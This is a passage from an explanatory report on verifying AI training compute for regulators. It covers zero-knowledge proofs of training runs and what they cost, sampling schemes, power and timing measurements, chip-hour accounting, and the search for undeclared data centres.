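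However, sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results, so the answer can depend on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example of adding 1,000, 4 and 4. Sumcheck regroups the additions, so it would reject results that a chip had calculated correctly. Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, but then the developer proves a slightly different computation from the one its chips performed.

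### A proposal for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that this gap is unacceptable for training, where the aim is to show what the chips actually did. They proposed a design for pretraining dense models, such as the one in the running example:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to its dataset, its starting weights and a specification listing every operation in a training step.
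2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one full step on them according to the specification.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results for each layer at every step. Network taps, like those that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for a data centre's outside cables, hash the traffic between machines.
4. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the verifier reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number decides which steps and results to check.
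5. The developer recomputes those parts on its own chips and proves that they match the hashes, the taps' records and the specification.

The verifier picks 4,605 entries from a sampled matrix product, and the proof recalculates each one with the same rounding as the chip, rather than using sumcheck. It splits every number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all whole numbers, and checks that the rounding followed the standard rules. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of picking none of the wrong ones would be about 1 in 10^20.

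The guarantee for the whole run is weaker because the developer proves only a sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps were false, an audit of 1,000 steps would miss them all about once in 23,000 audits. If only one step in a million were false, the same audit would miss it 99.9% of the time. Missing such a rare false step matters little for a compute threshold, because a developer can't hide much compute in one step.

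To enforce a threshold, the developer publishes a limit before training. Each proof adds a step's operations to a running count and shows that the count is still within the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways for a developer to understate its compute:

| What the developer hides | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The weights don't fit the shapes in the specification |
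| More layers | The hashed results stop before the real model ends, and there is too much network traffic |
| More data | Some steps used examples that aren't in the committed dataset |
| More steps | The taps count more exchanges between machines than the declared steps need |

The chance of catching hidden data after Q random checks is

1 − α^(−Q)

where α is the real amount of data divided by the declared amount. Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice as much data as it declared. The example developer would need to hide only about 4%, and the verifier would need 118 checks to have the same chance of noticing.

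These arguments are about a design that nobody has built. The taps also can't record traffic inside a machine, and they would miss a run on machines they weren't connected to. The count is based on the operations in the specification, so the rule still has to define whether calculations that chips repeat to save memory count towards the threshold.

The design also reveals more than whether the run stayed under the limit, because the running count is public. In the example, the verifier would learn the run's total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which the developer may have wanted to hide. The developer could probably fix this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the count instead, with a range proof that the count is below the limit.

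### What remains unsolved

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems and call proving the backward pass the riskiest. Li and Fan have proved the backward pass for a small network, but in whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has done so for a language model with the rounding that chips use, and a fundamental obstacle to doing that would force a redesign.

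The proof also needs chips that give exactly the same result every time, which is hardest to achieve in the backward pass of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. Another problem is that the taps capture packets, not matrices. The software that moves data between chips has no stable public format, so the verifier cannot yet reliably tell which numbers a packet contains.

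Silent chip errors, which can make an honest developer look guilty, would also be common. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 720 to 7,200 errors over the example run. They don't yet have a test that distinguishes these errors from false results disguised as errors.

The design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many leading developers now use, or training spread over several data centres. To cover mixture-of-experts models, the developer would have to commit at every step to which parameters each token used. For reinforcement learning, it would have to prove that the model itself had generated the answers it learned from.

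### Hiding the architecture

Most systems make the model's architecture public because the number of layers and the size of each matrix determine which equations the verifier has to check. Liang and colleagues, for example, have the developer and the auditor agree on the architecture before the developer commits to the weights. Even the number of rounds in a sumcheck can reveal the approximate length of a matrix's rows, since 14 rounds mean that they have between 8,193 and 16,384 entries.

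A threshold proof may not hide a developer's total compute if the model's architecture is public. A verifier that also knows the batch size and the number of steps could calculate that the example developer used exactly 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and 17 trillion tokens, even though the developer proved only that it was below some limit.

Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, hide the architecture by adding another proof. They treat a neural network as a graph of matrix operations. The developer first produces messages proving that every operation is correct. Sending these messages would expose the graph, so the developer instead sends a second proof that they would have passed the check. The verifier can confirm the result without learning how the operations fit together.

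Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead use one public checking program for every model. The program reads the developer's specification as a secret input, and the verifier sees only the specification's hash. This addresses a drawback of zero-knowledge proofs that Baker and colleagues had listed, the loss of architectural secrecy. The verifier could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. The researchers say regulators already receive this information, but a rival state would not.

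### Repeating the question

Zero knowledge protects the witness, but the verifier always learns whether the statement is true. If it can choose a new threshold each time, it can halve the range of possible totals with every proof, as with the AI inspector's yes-or-no answers. Starting again from a range of 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, the example run's total would narrow as follows:

| Proof | The developer proves that its total is | Remaining range (× 10^26 FLOP) |
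|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.00–10.0 |
| 2 | below 3.16 × 10^26 | 1.00–3.16 |
| 3 | below 1.78 × 10^26 | 1.00–1.78 |
| 4 | below 1.33 × 10^26 | 1.00–1.33 |
| 5 | below 1.15 × 10^26 | 1.00–1.15 |
| 6 | below 1.07 × 10^26 | 1.00–1.07 |

After six proofs, a verifier that knew the size of the model could estimate that the developer used between 16.7 and 17.9 trillion tokens. If it knew the chip count and the dates, it could also put utilisation between 38.6% and 41.5%. Each proof would be perfectly zero-knowledge, but together they would reveal most of what the developer wanted to hide.

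Refusing to answer doesn't help much. A developer that proves its total is below 3.16 × 10^26 and then declines to prove that it is below 10^26 has probably revealed that the total lies between the two. This could happen even if no verifier is trying to learn the total, because a developer that sells its models in several countries could face a different threshold in each.

The safest arrangement is for governments to agree in advance on a short list of thresholds and accept one proof per run, showing that the run's total compute lies between two of them. Anyone can check such a proof, so the developer could send the same file to every regulator.

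## What does it cost to prove a training run in zero knowledge?

Range proofs over sealed meter readings are small and take little computing. Proving that a model came from a particular training run takes far more, because the developer has to prove the arithmetic itself. The verifier can usually check the proof in seconds, but producing it can take thousands of times as much computing as the original work. Proving every step of the example run would therefore take far more computing than the run did. It might be practical to prove a small random sample of steps, though nobody has yet shown this for the pretraining of a language model.

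### What researchers have measured

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the full training of a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. The proof took ten minutes, after an hour spent on commitments. In 2024, Kaizen, from Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of its 10-million-parameter VGG-11 network. ZKAudit, also from 2024, took five and a half minutes per step on a network a third of that size.

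Also in 2024, zkLLM handled language models by proving only a forward pass. The proof took 803 seconds on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens.

Researchers began to prove training steps on large language models in 2025, but only for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to a finished model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the forward pass, backward pass and update of one LoRA step on one text. This took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and up to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. If every step needed fresh commitments, proving 1,000 steps on the slowest model would take one GPU about nine days, while the training itself takes minutes.

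*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step but doesn't give the size of the model, so it is hard to know how impressive this is.

Liang and colleagues published zkLLMPoT in October 2026, with proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Its name refers to "proof of training", but the system only scores a finished model, so these times don't show how long it would take to prove how the developer trained the model or how much compute the training used.

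Liang and colleagues also got those seconds by timing the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, not by timing one complete proof. For some model sizes, they estimated the time for non-linear functions from tests at other sizes. They count the commitment to the weights separately. At their rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, that commitment would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model.

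The table combines their figures with those in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a comparison by the researchers who built ReplayAudit. The table also includes DeepProve, a 2026 system that proves whole answers from small language models. Hardware and security settings differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. Times after a plus sign are for commitments, and a dash means the comparisons give no figure.

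| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Memory | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Whole training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | – | 600 s + 3,690 s | – | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million | – | 882 s + 218 s | – | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million | – | 328 s | – | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
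| zkLLM (2024) | One forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 | 803 s | Up to 40 GB | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step on one text | 3–13 billion | One A100 | 122–249 s + 156–554 s | Under 80 GB | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole generated answer | 124–270 million | Ordinary processors | 0.34–0.94 s per token | 60–260 GB | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s |
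| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Main operations of one forward pass, 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | One A100 | 41–59 s + 138–206 s | Up to 40 GB | 17–20 MB | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | One A100 | 131 s | Up to 40 GB | – | Under 0.5 s |

The memory and proof sizes for DeepProve come from tests by Xia and colleagues, who re-ran several of the systems and often got worse results than published. A public version of zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. That is nearly twice the published time, which was for a model almost twice as large. The code also accepted proofs after the researchers had changed the model's weights, so it doesn't yet tie a proof to a particular model.

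One LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model took 253 seconds to prove, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took 40 seconds, although Liao and colleagues had reported about two seconds. Different text lengths may explain some of the gap. Wang worked on both studies, so the slower result doesn't come from a rival group.

For small models, checking a proof of training may take almost as long as redoing the computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites VeriML, a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a training run. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the computation took 1.5 seconds, generating the proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took 1.2 seconds. According to the same paper, the verifier usually needs to know the training procedure to check the proof, even though developers often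 treat that procedure as a trade secret.

### What the example run would cost

zkLLM's published speed gives a rough idea of the cost of proving the example run. It works out at about 0.392 seconds per token, so proving one forward pass for each of the run's 17 trillion tokens would take

1.73 × 10^13 tokens × 0.392 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^12 seconds

or about 215,000 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one GPU working for a year. The run itself takes about 8,200 GPU-years. If a GPU-hour cost $2, the developer would pay about $144 million for the training and $3.8 billion for the proofs.

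This estimate covers only the forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, and the example model is 77 times as large as the one that zkLLM proved. If proving time grew in proportion, the proofs would take about 50 million GPU-years, or 6,000 times the GPU time of the run itself.

That is probably too pessimistic. Liang and colleagues found that proving time rose only 8.3-fold between models whose sizes differed by a factor of 104, although the time to commit to the weights rose roughly in proportion to size. By that pattern, a model 77 times as large would take about seven times as long to prove. The A100 is also an older chip. If newer chips generated proofs three times as fast, the proofs would still cost about 200 times as much as the training.

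Proving a random sample is far cheaper than proving the whole run. If the developer has already committed to its records, a verifier could pick 300 random passages of 2,048 tokens and ask for proofs of only those. At zkLLM's speed, these proofs would take about 67 GPU-hours and cost $134. If 1% of the passages were false, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false passage.

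However, this sample would show only that the recorded predictions followed from the committed model and text. It wouldn't show that the developer updated the model correctly, because each update in the example depends on about 17 million tokens, or 8,300 passages. Proving the forward passes for 300 whole steps would take about 63 GPU-years, less than 1% of the run's compute. Adding the backward pass and scaling up in proportion to the model's size raises the estimate to nearly 15,000 GPU-years, more than the run itself.

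The verifier therefore also has to sample within each step, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check a few thousand entries of a sampled matrix product and leave the rest unproved.

### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues found that no single cost dominates in every system. Three matter most for language models.

The developer has to commit to every large table of numbers in the computation and later prove what particular parts of those tables contain. In the LoRA tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the second task took 47% of proving time for a 64-token text and 26% for a 2,048-token text. Within that task, the work on the model's original weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length.

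A developer can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, which helps with finished models and LoRA, but pretraining changes all the weights at every step. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, one commitment to a trillion parameters would take about 37 GPU-hours. Repeating it for each of the example run's million steps would take more than 4,000 GPU-years, about half as much compute as the training, not counting the proofs. Ordinary hashes take much less compute, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use those during training and leave the heavier cryptography for the samples.

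Of the non-linear functions that need lookup tables, softmax takes the longest to prove. It turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one. Attention applies it to a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. In zkLLMPoT, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on the smaller models. The main matrix multiplications with the model's weights took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, though they make up most of the work when a chip runs the model normally.

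**Number formats.** AI chips are fast partly because they use short numbers, often 16 bits long. Many proofs use whole numbers of about 256 bits, and a chip needs many small operations to multiply two of them. The developer also has to recalculate every intermediate result in this format. This recalculation took between a third and almost half of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' tests of zkLLM.

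The recalculation usually rounds the model's numbers to a coarser scale. Allen and colleagues note that training tolerates this rounding less well than running a finished model does. Proving the chip's own floating-point rounding would avoid the problem, but nobody has measured how much computation this adds to proving a full training step of a language model.

Memory is a separate limit. Proving a LoRA step on the 13-billion-parameter model took at least 45 GB, so it didn't fit on a 40 GB GPU, but it finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one. Provers save memory by handling one layer at a time. If the example model had 100 layers, each would have 10 billion parameters, nearly as many as the largest whole model in these tests.

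### Which costs are falling?

Proofs for finished models are getting faster. In 2025, zkGPT took about 0.68 seconds per token for GPT-2. In 2026, DeepProve reported 0.34 to 0.47 seconds and zkAgent about 0.30. The servers differed, so these figures are only a rough sign that proving time halved in a year.

The company Attestable claims a much bigger improvement, proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the forward passes for 17 trillion tokens would take about 10,400 GPU-years, which is close to the GPU time of the example run. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the claim, says that the company calls its results alpha and hadn't declared which proof system it used. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders had no way to repeat the tests.

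Commitments are also getting faster to compute. Xia and colleagues cite a 2025 design for reprogrammable chips that sped up one kind of commitment by up to 264 times compared with software on an ordinary processor. In their own tests on one block of a language model, commitments that rely on hashes cut total proving time by about a third compared with the more common kind, but made the proof seven times as large.

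Hardware designers have made less progress on the other two parts of proving, lookups for non-linear functions and the recalculation of intermediate results. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, none specifically targets the lookups, and only one speeds up the recalculation. Only three of the 20 teams tested their designs on neural networks, and all three used image-recognition models.

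Speeding up one part of a proof often does little to speed up the whole. A 2026 system called Chimera made the sumcheck part almost eight times as fast, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then took most of the time. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, some of which helped and some hurt, and proving time went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

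A developer can also save time by proving less. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that small changes to a model's input won't change its answer. Finding the bounds takes a long search, so the search runs outside the proof, which shows only that the bounds are correct. This took five minutes for a network with 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times as large as earlier systems could handle. Training might allow similar shortcuts, though most of its work is plain arithmetic with no search to leave out.

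Proofs that take less computation to produce can also leave room for cheating. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company keeps a model's official size but chooses weights that reduce the real computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. A developer could then claim that its chips were busy serving customers with a huge model and use the saved time for undeclared training.

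### Is the cost fundamental?

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways for states to verify AI agreements, none of which is a zero-knowledge proof. The methods rely on security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. To check a computation, Baker and colleagues would have trusted machines repeat part of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies of AI governance describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models.

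Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost of proving a training run in zero knowledge is "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental", meaning that it comes from how existing systems work. Those systems prove the whole computation in a number format that suits the proof. Their June 2026 proposal would prove only samples of the computation, in the chips' own number formats. They expect their approach to add less than 10% to the cost of training. They think a proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips to arrive.

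The sceptics are right that proving an entire training run is too expensive. Suppose that full proofs of the example run now cost 200 to 6,000 times as much as the run. Proofs would have to become 2,000 to 60,000 times cheaper to cost 10% as much as the run. If their cost halved every year, this would take 11 to 16 years, and the models would keep growing in the meantime.

The case for sampling is much stronger, but the estimate of less than 10% looks optimistic. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning so that trusted hardware can recheck samples later. It slowed training by 11–36%, which would lengthen the example's 60 days to between 67 and 82. Xia and colleagues' own ReplayAudit caused a roughly similar slowdown, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to record results across thousands of chips.

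A developer could accept sampled proofs thousands of times slower than the original computation if the proofs removed the need for a guarded evaluation site. A verifier could repeat 300 forward passes of a 13-billion-parameter model in minutes, but would have to do so inside such a site to protect the developer's secrets. Guards for one site might cost $2 million a year, which at $2 per GPU-hour would pay for about 114 GPU-years of proving.

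## How would anyone know that a confidential report is complete?

A developer can pass every check described so far and still leave a training run out of its report. Its meter readings can be genuine, its sealed log can match the hashes, and its zero-knowledge proof can show that the total adds up. These checks apply only to records the developer chose to make, so a run it never recorded has no hash to challenge.

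To know whether a confidential report is complete, a verifier needs evidence from outside the report about how many chips the developer has and how much work they could have done.

### Where compute can go missing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and that it followed the rules. It also has to look for undeclared work in known data centres and for undeclared data centres.

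A developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier has a 30% chance of finding a hidden site and a 90% chance of catching a violation with each of the other three checks. Its chance of catching a careful cheater is then about 30%, and better proofs about declared work won't raise it. A developer could also split a violation between known and hidden sites, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

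### Accounting for every chip-hour

At a known data centre, the verifier can check completeness much as an auditor balances accounts:

chips × time = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

In the running example, 50,000 chips run for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared jobs and idle time account for only 95% of that. The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours could be a clock error or a hidden job that kept 2,500 chips busy for the whole period. At 40% utilisation, that job would have used about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's notification threshold. If the same 5% went unexplained for a year, a hidden job could use about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

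When a developer rents its chips, the bills give an independent total of the hours used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours they billed. Providers would also have to share information about customers that use more than one of them.

Converting declared work from FLOP into chip-hours is harder, because the result depends on utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the example run's 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP accounts for all 72 million chip-hours. But if the developer's engineers had secretly reached 50%, the run would have taken only 57.6 million chip-hours, leaving 14.4 million, enough for another 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

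In one of three approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would assume that every developer uses its chips efficiently, for example at 50%. Developers could then no longer hide work by claiming low efficiency, but an honest developer that reached only 40% would seem to have 14.4 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, although between rival states that would mean handing over technology.

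The verifier could instead estimate the operations from physical measurements and limit how many the chips may repeat. If the rule allowed 1.5 operations for each one the model needs, a developer that repeated nothing could use a third of the measured operations for something else. Banning repeats would solve this but make training much less efficient. Third, the verifier could count only chip-hours whose power or network traffic matches the declared work, using classifiers like those described earlier. This would fail if a developer could do the declared work in less time while keeping the same pattern.

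### How much work can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might give an upper limit on the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to cheat.

The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. A few high-energy operations can therefore draw the same power as many low-energy ones, which makes it difficult to infer the number of operations from power draw. On NVIDIA A100 chips, multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the values. The lowest-energy 8-bit operations added only about 0.51 picojoules each.

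The researchers express hidden work as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period if it ran the declared format at full speed. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, the hidden work can't exceed either of these limits:

energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time: (1 − h) × 2

The energy limit exists because the verifier has to allow for the version of the declared work that uses the most energy, while the operator may have run the one that uses the least. The 0.26 covers uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it isn't calculating. The time limit is the capacity that the declared work leaves free, doubled because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. The fraction can exceed one because the hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format.

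This is an upper bound that possibly no real schedule reaches. To measure how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. One job did only the declared work. The other did that work with less energy and used the rest for hidden operations, which came to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

The ceiling falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The last column of the table applies the ceiling to the example cluster, whose full capacity over 60 days is 2.59 × 10^26 FLOP. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues calculated the ceiling for a single chip and left open how to extend it to a whole facility.

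| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Largest hidden fraction | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a tested language-model layer | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| The chip was already warmed up | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

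Re-running the work helps only if the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the developer's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules, based on differences of 2–3% between A100s. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might apply to chips from different manufacturers, the fraction would be about 0.54. The fraction also stays close to 1 unless the verifier knows the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, which no one can yet check reliably.

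The third row is an assumption about what the cheat would compute. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless, so the researchers measured one layer of a real language model, compressed to 8-bit numbers and processing real text. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Some other useful computation might use less. The last row excludes the low power draw of a cold, unused chip, since a chip that has been working throughout can't be in that state.

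If the hidden work were training a large model, it would probably need 16-bit numbers. That assumption would lower the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

All these figures come from one type of GPU, and from the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers couldn't control the clock speed, and an operator with that control might hide more.

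Power readings seem more useful for recognising the type of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulations of a whole data centre's power, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Checking idle time and declared work

A developer can also hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check whether a chip is idle without trusting its software. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with other work.

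Some of the puzzles test how fast the chip can calculate. Language models running on the same GPU affected the results, but these puzzles have to run continuously, so they use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work. Another puzzle tests memory: the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that uses it. In 550 tests, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the H100's. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the H100's memory alongside the data, so the delay revealed its presence.

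The memory test would suit chips that are supposed to be idle, because a working chip usually needs the 60 GB. It would miss a small model that fits in the remaining space. Monfared and colleagues also propose identifying the type of GPU from its rounding errors, but this can't distinguish two chips of the same type, so an undeclared chip could be tested in place of a declared one. They haven't measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they say the results are not cryptographic proof.

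A developer could also exaggerate its declared work to cover undeclared jobs. Re-running random samples, as in the replay tests described earlier, shows whether the recorded results are right, but doesn't by itself show that the work was necessary. A developer might declare the same job several times or include unnecessary calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates, inspecting the code, and requiring intermediate results that the verifier can reproduce. They consider finding the unnecessary calculations the hardest part.

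Between rival states, the re-running has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order." The paper proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. The chips could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, so the verifier wouldn't need to account for everything they did.

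### Chips that nobody declared

Accounting for known chips doesn't show whether others exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 10,000 chips like those in the example would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in under ten months.

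Public records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The facilities Epoch identified held only 15% of the chips. Epoch was looking for large sites, and a government with intelligence agencies and inspectors could find more. But smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer traces of any kind.

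Checking for completeness is easier if it starts with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and comparing them with declared stocks. If the example developer had declared 50,000 chips but the records showed it had bought 60,000, it would have to explain where the other 10,000 were. The paper also discusses inspecting aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre.

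New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement began. Even then, they would have to find millions of existing chips, some of which have been resold.

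### Combining independent checks

Because each of their six verification methods has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining the methods in layers, each of which would cover all four checks by itself. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would catch it.

That independence is easier to believe when one of the layers relies on people instead of devices. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and some may know about a run that appears in no record. Others may know only that a cluster was busy in a month when it was reported as idle. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send staff to an office that the verifier controls, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant. This needs little new technology, but whether it works depends on how many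 people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

### What a tighter bound costs in secrecy

A few ordinary electricity meters could measure the power use of a whole data centre. To measure each chip's power precisely, engineers might have to insert a device between the chip and its power supply in thousands of servers. These readings would make it harder to hide work, but they could also help someone identify the developer's models, as Chaudhuri and colleagues showed. Re-running the work gives a better estimate of how much computation it needs, but the verifier's computers then need the model, code and data. Estimating the highest utilisation a developer could achieve also requires knowing how good its engineers are.

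Baker and colleagues would reduce the exposure by keeping the readings on site, where inspectors would examine them under supervision. The developer could take apart a random sample of the measuring devices to look for hidden functions. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, although a government would have to let foreign officials into its data centres.

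The smaller the hidden run a verifier wants to rule out, the more a developer has to reveal. At 40% utilisation, the example's 50,000 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to account for about 84% of that work, and rough figures might be enough for that. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, it has to account for more than 98%.
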